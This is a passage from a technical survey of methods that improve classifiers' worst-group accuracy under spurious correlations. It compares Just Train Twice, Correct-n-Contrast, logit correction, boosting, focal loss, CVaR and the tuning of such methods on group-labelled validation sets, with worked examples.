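Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) take the second route in *Correct-N-Contrast*. They observed that networks do badly on their worst group when their representations (the outputs of the last hidden layer) differ greatly between examples of the same class with different attributes. They prove that within a class, the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss is at most a constant times the average distance between such representations, plus a term that shrinks as the groups grow. For 56 waterbirds on land and 95% confidence, that term alone is 0.73 times the largest possible loss, so the theorem motivates the method but guarantees little for a group that small.

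The method treats the prediction of a regularized first model as a guess at the attribute. For each training example, called the anchor, it draws two sets of others:

- *Positives* have the same label as the anchor but a different first-model prediction.
- *Negatives* have a different label but the same prediction.

If the anchor is a waterbird that the first model classified correctly, probably because the bird is on water, the positives are waterbirds the model mistook for landbirds and the negatives are landbirds it mistook for waterbirds. With two classes, every anchor-positive or anchor-negative pair contains one example from the error set and one from outside it.

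Let $z$ be the anchor's representation, scaled to length 1, and let $z_m^+$ and $z_n^-$ be those of the $M$ positives and $N$ negatives. The contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z_m^+ / \tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(z \cdot z_k^+ / \tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \exp(z \cdot z_n^- / \tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Take one positive, one negative and $\tau = 0.5$. If the representation mostly reflects the background, the anchor might have a similarity of 0.2 to the positive and 0.8 to the negative, for a loss of 1.46. If it mostly reflects the bird, the similarities might be reversed, and the loss would be 0.26. The network trains on a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary cross-entropy, so it learns to classify at the same time.

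In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Correct-n-Contrast reached 88.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. Just Train Twice reached 83.8% and 81.5%, and group DRO, which used the true group labels, reached 89.9% and 88.9%. The gain comes from how Correct-n-Contrast chooses positive and negative examples. When the researchers chose them by class alone, as in standard contrastive training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, no better than ERM.

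Correct-n-Contrast also tolerates wrong guesses somewhat better than upweighting does. On a version of Colored MNIST, the researchers replaced each true colour with a random one with probability 25%. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2% for Correct-n-Contrast and from 78.4% to 43.6% for Just Train Twice.

It is slow, and its average accuracy on text is low. Qiu and colleagues measured a time overhead of 550% over ERM, nearly three times that of Just Train Twice. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, about the same as for Just Train Twice, but its average accuracy was 81.7%, about ten points below both Just Train Twice and ERM.

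### Correcting the outputs during training

Clark and colleagues used a product of experts, which changes the final model's outputs instead of the weights on the training examples. It adds the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the final model's class scores, or *logits*, during training and drops that term at test time.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, add a slightly different term. They use the first model only to guess an example's attribute $a$, then add the logarithm of how often each label occurs with that attribute in the training data. With $f_y(x)$ for the final model's score for label $y$, the score used in training is

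$$s_y(x) = f_y(x) + \log \hat{P}(y, a)$$

In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, 184 of the 4,795 training images show landbirds on water and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Suppose the first model classifies an image as a waterbird, so the method treats the background as water, and the final model still scores both labels at 0.

| | Landbird | Waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| Final model's score | 0 | 0 |
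| Added term | log(184 / 4,795) = −3.26 | log(1,057 / 4,795) = −1.51 |
| Probability during training | 15% | 85% |

If the bird is a landbird, the loss is 1.91, and if it is a waterbird, 0.16. The gradient on the correct class's score is 5.7 times as large for the landbird. To reach even odds in training, the final model has to score "landbird" 1.75 higher than "waterbird". Without the added term at test time, that difference gives "landbird" a probability of 85%. For a waterbird on land, the model has to score "waterbird" 4.13 higher than "landbird", because that combination is even rarer. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) compares the correction to a soft mask over labels that rarely occur with the attribute. Its version uses no group labels, even for tuning.

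Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions this loss leads to the classifier with the best accuracy averaged equally over all groups, which may not have the best worst-group accuracy. The estimated frequencies determine the size of the correction, so there is no upweight factor to tune. Their first model is the GCE network from Learning from Failure, which they train alongside the final model, updating the frequencies after each batch. The method still depends on the GCE network following the shortcut. If that network correctly classifies a landbird on water, the method treats the image as a majority example with a land background.

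Worst-group accuracy was 90.5% on Waterbirds, 88.1% on CelebA and 70.3% on CivilComments. These scores come from using the correction with a second technique, which adds variety by blending each likely minority image with a majority image of the same class. Another experiment tested the two techniques separately on portraits. The task was to tell young people from old, with gender as the spurious attribute and a minority share of 0.5%. Accuracy on minority images was 56.9% for ERM, 63.2% with blending alone, 66.5% with the correction alone and 69.7% with both. Learning from Failure, which uses weights instead, reached 62.2%.

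Another experiment, on Corrupted CIFAR-10, used the true groups, so differences in detection could not affect the results. Weighting raised accuracy on balanced test data from 39.5% to 42.1%, while logit correction raised it to 54.3%. Together with the CelebA results of Correct-n-Contrast and logit correction, this suggests that weighting often makes poor use of the examples a first model finds.

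### Group DRO on inferred groups

Group DRO can also use inferred groups instead of the true ones, as in EIIL. GEORGE, a 2020 method, forms its groups by clustering a network's representations within each class. Neither method needs a fixed upweight factor.

The results depend heavily on the groups. Zhang and colleagues list 76.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for GEORGE and 77.2% for EIIL, both below Just Train Twice. On CelebA, EIIL reached 81.7% but GEORGE only 54.9%, compared with 47.7% for ERM.

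Group DRO minimizes the worst average loss only among the groups it is given. In Just Train Twice's error set for CelebA, about one in nine misclassified blond people is a man. If group DRO treated all the misclassified blond people as one group, it could lower that group's average loss by improving mostly on the women.

### Training on a small balanced subset

A developer can discard most of the majority examples instead of giving minority examples more weight. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for testing robustness, cites a 2020 finding by Sagawa and others that this can work in networks large enough to fit all their training data, where upweighting the minority fails. Removing examples can move the boundary that such a network learns, but reweighting them cannot. The disadvantage is that data is lost, and in the idealized last-layer case of Stromberg and colleagues,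 discarding examples until the classes were equal gave higher error rates than the best weight did.

Fazla and Hashemi choose the subset by scoring each example twice, once for its spurious feature and once for its core feature:

1. Train a biased model for a tenth of the usual epochs. After each epoch, give the examples with the lowest loss the most weight, which strengthens the reliance on the shortcut.
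2. Freeze this model and train a second one with the logarithm of the first one's probabilities added to its scores.
3. Average each example's loss over the epochs, separately for each model. A high average in the biased model suggests that the shortcut fails, and a high average in the second model suggests that the core feature is hard to learn.
4. Split the examples into two clusters by their losses in the biased model. Take the high-loss cluster first, then fill the remaining places from the low-loss cluster.

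A 10% subset of Waterbirds has about 480 images, and the full training set has 240 minority images, so with perfect clustering the subset would be half minority and half majority. To fill the majority half, the method sorts the low-loss cluster by core score, divides it into 50 bins of equal size and draws evenly from them, which is close to random sampling.

Ordinary training on this subset, with weights only to balance the classes, reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.2% on the full dataset and 62.2% on a random 10% of it. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% on the full dataset to 92.8% on the chosen subset. A subset with all the true minority images and random majority images had slightly better worst-group accuracy, at 92.7%, so the core score seems to add little on Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST, the researchers instead filled the subset with the majority images whose core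 feature was easiest. That gave 83.4%, compared with 71.7% for the subset built from true groups, although the result for the true-group subset varied by 14 points between runs.

Fazla and Hashemi train on the small subset for ten times as many epochs, so the final run takes as many steps as training on the full dataset. Computing the scores takes another 1.1 times as much compute as ERM. But reusing the subset to train other networks can save compute. A subset chosen with a ResNet-50 also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8 to 16 points in three other networks.

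The best subset size depends on how large the minority is. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% with a 10% subset to 88.6% at 40% and 83.5% at 60%, as the subset included more majority images. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs taken indoors or outdoors, 300 of the 1,800 training images are minority examples, and the best of the sizes tested was 40%.

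## Whether to fix the weights once or keep updating them: boosting, hard-example mining and worst-case optimization

Just Train Twice decides only once which examples to upweight. Most older methods that learn from mistakes update the weights after every round, or even every training step, giving more weight to whatever the current model gets wrong. This works well in boosting and object detection, but it has done worse at protecting small groups.

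### Boosting

Boosting combines many weak classifiers, each only somewhat better than guessing, into one accurate classifier. Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, gives the example of a spam filter built from rules of thumb, such as treating any email that contains "buy now" as spam. The best-known boosting algorithm is AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. It starts with equal weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. In each round $t$ it trains a classifier $h_t$ on the weighted examples, adds up the weight of the examples that $h_t$ misclassifies to get the weighted error $\varepsilon_t$, and updates the weights:

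$$w_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} w_i\,\beta_t & \text{if } h_t(x_i) = y_i \\ w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \beta_t = \frac{\varepsilon_t}{1-\varepsilon_t}$$

It then rescales the weights so they sum to 1 again. The final prediction is a vote of all the classifiers, each counting in proportion to $\log(1/\beta_t)$.

Suppose the first classifier gets 100 of 1,000 examples wrong. Its weighted error is 0.1, so $\beta$ is 1/9, and each misclassified example gets nine times the weight of a correctly classified one. The 100 mistakes keep their total weight of 0.1, while the total weight of the other 900 falls from 0.9 to 0.1. After rescaling, the mistakes carry half of the total weight. The same happens at any error rate below one half, because $(1-\varepsilon)\beta = \varepsilon$. On the new weights the first classifier does no better than a coin toss, so the second has to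 learn something different.

Freund and Schapire prove that the vote's error on the training set is at most the product of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}$ over all rounds, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the error in round $t$. If every round had an error of 0.1, each would multiply this bound by 0.6, and ten rounds would bring it below 1%. Freund and Schapire expect the errors to rise in practice, as the weights move away from the original data. If every round had an error of 0.4, ten rounds would lower the bound only to 82%.

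Just Train Twice also gives a model's mistakes more weight when training the next model, but it sets the upweight factor by tuning. The table compares its factors with those AdaBoost's rule would give for the same error sets, with set sizes estimated from Liu and colleagues' figures.

| Benchmark | Share of examples misclassified | AdaBoost's factor | Just Train Twice's factor | Share of total weight on the mistakes in Just Train Twice |
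|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5.4% | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| CelebA | 8.6% | 11 | 50 | 82% |
| MultiNLI | 29% | 2.4 | 6 | 71% |
| CivilComments | 11% | 7.8 | 6 | 43% |

On the first three datasets, tuning put far more weight on the mistakes than AdaBoost would. On Waterbirds, a model that always gave the opposite of the first model's answer would be right on 85% of the images in the second stage, but on only 5% of the original training images. The final model's average accuracy was 93.3%, so it evidently learned something other than reversing the first model's answers.

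Boosting runs for many rounds and keeps every classifier, while Just Train Twice runs one round of reweighting and discards the first model. A later classifier in AdaBoost can do badly on easy examples because the earlier classifiers still vote on those examples. The final model in Just Train Twice has to classify both the easy and the hard examples by itself.

The two methods also get the first model's mistakes in different ways. AdaBoost uses weak classifiers because they leave mistakes to correct, including on examples that are hard only because their labels are wrong. Just Train Twice uses a large neural network and stops training it early so that it still makes mistakes.

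### Hard examples in object detection

An object detector checks many regions of an image for objects, and nearly all of them contain only background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) note in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* that a detector that slides a window over the image may process 100,000 background regions for every object. For detectors that first narrow down the candidates, the ratio may still be 70 to 1.

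The standard remedy, *hard negative mining*, dates from the 1990s, when Sung and Poggio used it to train face detectors and called it *bootstrapping*. The developer trains a detector on all the objects and a small random set of background regions, runs it on a larger collection, adds its false alarms to the training set and trains again.

Outside support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, developers usually went through this cycle only once. The single-cycle version closely resembles Just Train Twice, except that the false alarms come from images the detector has not trained on. The detector can therefore train to convergence and still make informative mistakes. Automatic Feature Reweighting gets the same benefit by holding out 20% of the training data.

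When developers use hard-example mining to train support vector machines, they repeatedly drop examples that have become easy and add new hard ones. Felzenszwalb and others proved that a version of this procedure reaches the same solution as training on the full dataset. Updating the set is safe in this case because the objective still covers all the data, and working with a smaller set only saves computation.

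Training a deep network takes hundreds of thousands of small steps, and pausing repeatedly to search for hard examples would be too slow. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore choose the hard examples within each step, using a method called online hard example mining. Each step takes two images with about 4,000 candidate regions in total and computes the loss on every region. It removes regions that largely overlap one with a higher loss, then trains on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss.

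Online mining replaced a rule that kept one object for every three background regions. Without that rule, ordinary training lost about 3 points of mean average precision, the usual score for detectors. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that online mining does not need the rule because the loss on a neglected class rises until the method selects its examples again. Online mining improved the score by 2.4 points with the smaller of their two networks.

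Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, changed the loss function instead of selecting examples. They worked on detectors that evaluate about 100,000 locations per image in a single pass. With $p$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct label, their *focal loss* is

$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p, \qquad \gamma \ge 0$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. At $\gamma = 2$, the value that worked best, the loss is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy for an example with $p = 0.9$, but at most 4 times smaller for a misclassified one.

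Suppose an image has 100,000 background locations at $p = 0.99$ and 100 object locations at $p = 0.1$. Under cross-entropy, the background contributes a total loss of about 1,005 and the objects about 230, so the easy examples dominate even though the model has nearly learned them. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, the totals fall to 0.1 for the background and 187 for the objects.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, focal loss reached an average precision of 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of online hard example mining. With a smaller network, focal loss reached 34.0, compared with 31.1 for cross-entropy with tuned class weights. Online hard example mining discards easy examples, while focal loss keeps a small contribution from each.

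Both methods were meant to keep the many easy background examples from outweighing the objects in training, not to break a spurious correlation. Clark and colleagues' weighting and Signal is Harder use nearly the same factor as focal loss to address spurious correlations, but they take the probability from a separate biased model. Focal loss takes it from the model being trained, so a minority example loses its extra weight once that model fits it, even if the model has only memorized it. At $p = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 2$, the factor is 0.0001, whereas Just Train Twice would still count the same example 100 times on Waterbirds.

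### Optimizing for the worst part of the data

Boosting also has a worst-case interpretation. Schapire describes it as a repeated game in which one player chooses weights for the examples and the other chooses a classifier. If for every weighting there is a classifier with an error of at most $1/2 - \gamma$, then some weighted vote of classifiers labels every training example correctly, and the correct label leads by at least $2\gamma$ of the total vote.

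*Distributionally robust optimization* uses a similar game to train a single model. The model minimizes its loss under the worst weights from some allowed set. Group DRO allows any mixture of known groups. Without group labels, a common choice is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which limits how much weight any one example can have:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\theta) = \max_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) \quad \text{with } \sum_i q_i = 1,\;\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

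CVaR is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of the data with the highest losses. With ten examples and $\alpha = 0.2$, no weight can exceed 0.5, so the weighted loss is highest when the two examples with the highest losses each get half the weight. Training usually optimizes CVaR one batch at a time. *PERO* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted network traffic, describes this procedure as one where only examples with a loss above a threshold contribute to the training step.

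CVaR is appealing because it gives a guarantee without group labels. If a group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, its average loss is at most the CVaR, because one of the allowed weightings spreads the weight evenly over that group. A developer needs to know only how small the smallest group might be.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) used a close relative of CVaR for services that retrain on their users' data. If a speech recognizer works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it, so the next version has less of their speech to learn from and works even worse for them. The company may not know who belongs to which group, or even how many groups there are.

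Instead of capping each weight, Hashimoto and colleagues limited how far the weights as a whole could move from equal, measured by a chi-squared distance. For a suitable threshold $\eta$, this amounts to minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, \ell - \eta)^2\right]$$

With $\eta = 1$, an example with a loss of 0.5 contributes 0, one with a loss of 2 contributes 1, and one with a loss of 3 contributes 4. The method therefore ignores easy examples, as CVaR does, but also distinguishes among the hard ones.

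They first simulated two groups that began with equal size and accuracy. Users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate. Under ERM, small random differences grew, and in most runs the shrinking group lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining. With the robust method, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American and Standard American English. Crowdworkers retyped tweets with each system's help, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. They then used these answers to simulate repeated retraining. For the African-American English tweets, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%. It slightly lowered both for the other tweets.

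However, the guarantee can be loose. Hashimoto and colleagues expect it to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. It is loosest when a group that does well on average contains a few people with very high losses, because the method then works on those people instead of the worst group. They considered the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, university admissions or crime.

The guarantee can be very loose for classification. If a model misclassifies more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, the worst fraction $\alpha$ can consist entirely of errors, so the guarantee allows every group of that size an error rate of up to 100%. For example, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, and the ERM model with 97.3% average accuracy misclassifies 2.7% of the data. At $\alpha = 1.2\%$, the guarantee therefore sets no limit on the model's error rate for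 that group.

### Fixed and updated sets compared

Liu and colleagues compared CVaR with Just Train Twice, tuning both by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Benchmark | $\alpha$ chosen for CVaR | CVaR, worst group (average) | CVaR's gain over ERM | Just Train Twice's gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.2 | 75.9% (96.0%) | 3.3 points | 14.1 points |
| CelebA | 0.00852 | 64.4% (82.5%) | 17.2 points | 33.9 points |
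| MultiNLI | 0.5 | 68.0% (82.0%) | 0.1 points | 4.7 points |
| CivilComments | 0.5 | 60.5% (92.5%) | 3.1 points | 11.9 points |

CVaR helped substantially only on CelebA, where it also reduced average accuracy by 13 points. To see why, Liu and colleagues periodically recorded which training examples had the highest losses. On Waterbirds, the mix of groups in this set shifted back and forth. At some points it contained as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while the fixed error set of Just Train Twice contains nearly 90% of them. Liu and colleagues report that this group made up between 1% and 10% of the CVaR set. The upper figure looks too high, because the set is a fifth of the training data, or 959 images, and all 56 waterbirds on land would make up only 5.8% of it.

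The CelebA result shows how loose the guarantee is. There, $\alpha$ matched the size of the smallest group, so the CVaR set had room for exactly the 1,387 blond men. It contained only 13% of them, and the other 87% of the set came from other groups. With batches of 128 images, this $\alpha$ also bases each training step on about one image. On MultiNLI, the worst group was neutral sentence pairs with a negation word, and these steadily dropped out of the CVaR set during training.

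CVaR differs from Just Train Twice in several ways, including that it uses a set of a different size and gives no weight to examples outside it. A second experiment isolates the effect of updating. Liu and colleagues trained the first model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs and formed the error set as usual, but then replaced it every $K$ epochs with the final model's current errors. They retuned all the hyperparameters for each $K$.

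| Error set | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Updated every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| Updated every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Updated every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Updated every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Fixed | 93.3% | 86.7% |

On Waterbirds, updating the error set every 10 or 20 epochs did serious harm, but updating it every 30 epochs matched keeping it fixed, and updating it every 50 did 1.9 points better. The trend isn't smooth, since 20 epochs did worse than 10, and the differences among the best settings could be chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the set fixed appears to be critical, at least on this dataset, which is a broader claim than their results support.

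The result for updating the error set every 50 epochs may involve little updating. Liu and colleagues keep the version of the final model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. If that version came from the first 50 epochs, it was trained before the error set was ever updated. Its advantage over the standard method would then come from something else, such as stopping the first model at 50 epochs instead of 60.

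### Why frequent updating hurts

Liu and colleagues leave open why a fixed set works better. The most likely explanation is that a model's errors are no longer concentrated in the minority group once training has corrected its reliance on the shortcut.

Their results for the standard method show how large this effect could be. On Waterbirds, the final model's error is 6.7% on average and at most 13.3% on any group. The two minority groups make up 5% of the training data, so they can account for at most 0.7 of the 6.7 percentage points. If the model's error rates on the training images are similar, minority images would make up no more than about 10% of a new error set, compared with 46% of the original one. At least 46% of the new set would be landbirds on land, a group that the first model almost never misclassified.

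In at least 90% of the images in such a set, the background would match the bird. Upweighting the set would make the background a good cue again and push the model back towards the shortcut. Its errors would then be mostly minority images, and the cycle could repeat. This fits the swings in the CVaR set on Waterbirds and the poor results from updating every 10 or 20 epochs. Tracking the groups in each new error set would test this directly.

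Updating the weights causes problems in only some methods. Group DRO changes its weights at every training step and still beats Just Train Twice on all four benchmarks, because it uses known group labels. Learning from Failure also updates its weights continuously, but its signal comes from a second model that stays biased, and it loses nearly all of its benefit if that model is trained normally. Success seems to depend on whether the signal for minority membership stays reliable during training, rather than on whether the weights change.

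Another possible explanation is that weights lose their effect once a network fits all its training data, as they did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies this for both fixed and changing weights. Its simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the inputs to the parameters. The weights affect the parameters during training, but from a given starting point, only one combination of the inputs fits every example exactly. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore leads to the same model as ERM.

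They illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights that balance the two digits, and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved a similar result for very wide neural networks. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

This cannot explain why a fixed set beats an updated one, since the theorem applies to both. Regularization could still account for part of the gap between CVaR and Just Train Twice, because the tuned penalty on Waterbirds was ten times as strong for Just Train Twice as for CVaR. Regularization is less likely to explain the results of the recomputation experiment, because Liu and colleagues retuned the penalty for each updating interval.

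Liu and colleagues also suggest that a fixed error set makes better use of the validation data, because tuning can select a set that helps the groups of interest. With frequent updates, tuning directly controls only the first set and influences later ones indirectly, through training. This may partly explain the advantage of a fixed set, but the versions with frequent updates still performed poorly when tuned by worst-group accuracy.

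### Worst-case training since 2025

Recent results for CVaR show the same weakness. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tested several robust objectives on CivilComments, with 20 runs of each. ERM had a mean accuracy of 89.1% but a worst-group accuracy of only 2.2%. CVaR raised worst-group accuracy to 23.0%, while an extension of group DRO that uses the group labels reached 51.6%. CVaR achieved about 42% of the gain that labels allowed, and its worst-group accuracy varied about five times as much between runs.

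These scores are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, whose ERM model reached 57.4% on its worst group. About 89% of the comments in the training data are harmless, so an ERM model with 89.1% accuracy may be labeling almost every comment harmless. Much of CVaR's gain could then come from upweighting toxic comments in general, as with Just Train Twice on this dataset.

Methods without group labels often run group DRO on inferred groups (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*). Each example's group stays fixed, while training updates each group's weight according to its current loss. A group's weight can therefore fall once the model has learned it, without its examples being regrouped by the model's new errors.

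Even with correct groups, low training loss on a minority group does not guarantee high test accuracy, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out about group DRO. One reason, according to Jo, Kim and Chae, is that reweighting can only change how much the existing examples count, and a few dozen examples may represent their group poorly.

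Their extension of group DRO therefore also protects against small shifts in the network's representation of each example. The allowed shift is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. On Waterbirds, it would be about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The method needs group labels for the training data, so using it without them would again require inferring the groups first.

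## Tuning with a group-labelled validation set

Just Train Twice and most related methods train without group labels, but developers use group labels in the validation set to choose the hyperparameters. For Just Train Twice, these are the length of the first training run, the upweight factor, the learning rate, the penalty on large parameters and the epoch at which the final model stops training. Developers still commonly choose them by worst-group validation accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method this way, including methods designed to work without group labels.

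### Tuning for average accuracy instead

Liu and colleagues tuned three methods a second time, using average validation accuracy, to see how much the group labels matter. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
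| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods had lower worst-group accuracy than Liu and colleagues' ERM baseline, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. But Liu and colleagues had tuned that baseline for worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM models scored 60.0% and 41.1%, about the same as Just Train Twice tuned without group labels. Learning from Failure did much worse than either set of ERM models.

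Average accuracy is a poor guide for tuning because the smallest group barely affects it. Suppose one setting is 10 points more accurate than another on waterbirds on land, but 0.2 points less accurate on landbirds on land. When each group is weighted by its share of the training data, the gain adds 0.12 points to the average and the loss subtracts 0.15, so the other setting has the higher average. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average usually led to a weaker penalty and longer training, the conditions under which upweighting loses its effect.

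Idrissi and colleagues ran the same comparison for more methods. The next table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four standard benchmarks.

| Method | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class-balanced batches | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

ERM tuned with group labels beats group DRO tuned without them by 8 points, even though group DRO has a group label for every training example. This is a good reason for a developer who can collect only a few group labels to put them in the validation set.

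The size of the loss varies between experiments. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) lists published results for Just Train Twice without validation group labels of 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, somewhat above Liu and colleagues' figures. For Learning from Failure it lists 75.0% and 53.0%, far above Liu and colleagues' 44.1% and 24.4%. Across the paper's four benchmarks, Just Train Twice averages 76.2% with the labels and 58.9% without them, compared with 63.9% for ERM without them. Waterbirds may also understate the problem because its validation set is balanced. Unless the developer reweights the groups, average accuracy on that set gives the minority groups far more weight than they have in training.

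### How long to train the first model

Liu and colleagues trained the first model on Waterbirds for between 20 and 100 epochs, and the final model's worst-group accuracy was high only when that first run lasted 40 to 60. Pezeshki and colleagues give a similar example for methods that split the Waterbirds training data by a first model's errors. Worst-group accuracy was 79% with stopping at exactly the right epoch and 68% without it. Exact stopping thus closed about 70% of the gap between ERM (61%) and group DRO with the true groups (87%), while imprecise stopping closed about a quarter.

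The range of 40 to 60 epochs also depends on the other settings. Liu and colleagues' best learning rate on Waterbirds was 0.00001, with batches of 64 images, so their first model learned slowly. Idrissi and colleagues searched the same range of epochs, but their best setting for Just Train Twice had a learning rate 100 times as high, at 0.001, and batches of four, which meant 16 times as many training steps per epoch.

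If their first model also used these settings, it had probably memorized nearly the whole training set by epoch 40. The error set would then be almost empty, making Just Train Twice nearly the same as ERM. This could explain why their Waterbirds scores for the two methods were so close, at 85.6% and 85.5%. It would also make their result weaker evidence that the original finding replicates. Developers should therefore search for the stopping epoch again whenever they change the learning rate or batch size.

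Neither Kumar's blurring test nor XRM, the method that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, requires this choice.

### How many labels are enough

Liu and colleagues also tuned Just Train Twice on smaller validation sets. The group sizes in the table are based on the assumption that these sets kept the same group proportions as the full set.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds on land | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Blond men | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
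|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 86.7% | 182 | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 27 | 84.0% | 36 | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 13 | 86.9% | 18 | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 7 | 76.0% | 9 | 82.2% |

According to the table's caption, the drop at one twentieth of the validation set occurs on CelebA, but in the table's numbers and the main text it occurs on Waterbirds. On this evidence, about 120 labelled images were enough for Waterbirds and about 1,000 for CelebA.

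These numbers are probably too low for a new problem. Liu and colleagues chose from only three combinations of learning rate and penalty on each image dataset, all taken from Sagawa and colleagues, who had used full group labels. On CelebA they tried only one and two epochs for the first model. Nine images of blond men may be enough to reject a setting that gets most of them wrong, but too few to distinguish 80% accuracy from 85%.

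*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested a harder and perhaps more realistic case. Most of its validation sets had 200 images, with only two in each minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers chose settings by the mean of the four group accuracies instead of the lowest. Even then, one minority image could change the score by 12.5 points, and they concluded that tuning was unreliable. They did not test Just Train Twice, but it would face the same problem. They also argue that papers with many minority examples in their validation sets overestimate how well methods work in practice.

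The uncertainty is easy to calculate for a single group. If a model's true accuracy on the group is $p$ and the validation set has $n$ examples of it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true accuracy of 80%, this gives:

| Examples in the smallest group | Value of one example | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 points | 7.3 points | 66% to 94% |
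| 100 | 1 point | 4.0 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 0.25 points | 2.0 points | 76% to 84% |

Halving the error requires four times as many examples from that group, and adding examples from other groups doesn't help. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) cites a theorem with the same square-root dependence on group size that covers all groups and all candidate models at once, but its constants are too large for it to guarantee anything at 30 or 100 examples.

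Comparing two settings on the same images removes some noise, but often not enough. Suppose two models score 80% and 85% on a group of 100 images, with ten images that only the second gets right and five that only the first does. The 5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so it could easily be chance.

Searching through many settings adds another error, because the best validation score is partly due to luck. If 50 settings all had a true accuracy of 80% and their scores were independent, the best would score about 95% on average with 30 examples and between 88% and 89% with 100. In practice, models trained with different settings make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but the best score is still likely to be too high. A fair estimate needs a separate test set with group labels.

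### Which groups to label

Liu and colleagues point out that a developer must already know about the spurious correlation to label the validation data. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* tests what happens when the developer labels the wrong groups. The researchers built four datasets, each with a class label, a spurious attribute and a second attribute. In the X-ray dataset, for example, the label was fluid around the lungs, the spurious attribute was a pacemaker, and the second attribute was the patient's sex.

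The spurious attribute matched the label in 95% of training examples for one sex and 80% for the other. The validation data had the same skew, but in the test data all eight combinations of label, spurious attribute and sex were equally common. A model that relied on the spurious attribute could therefore show a gap between men and women even if sex played no part in causing it.

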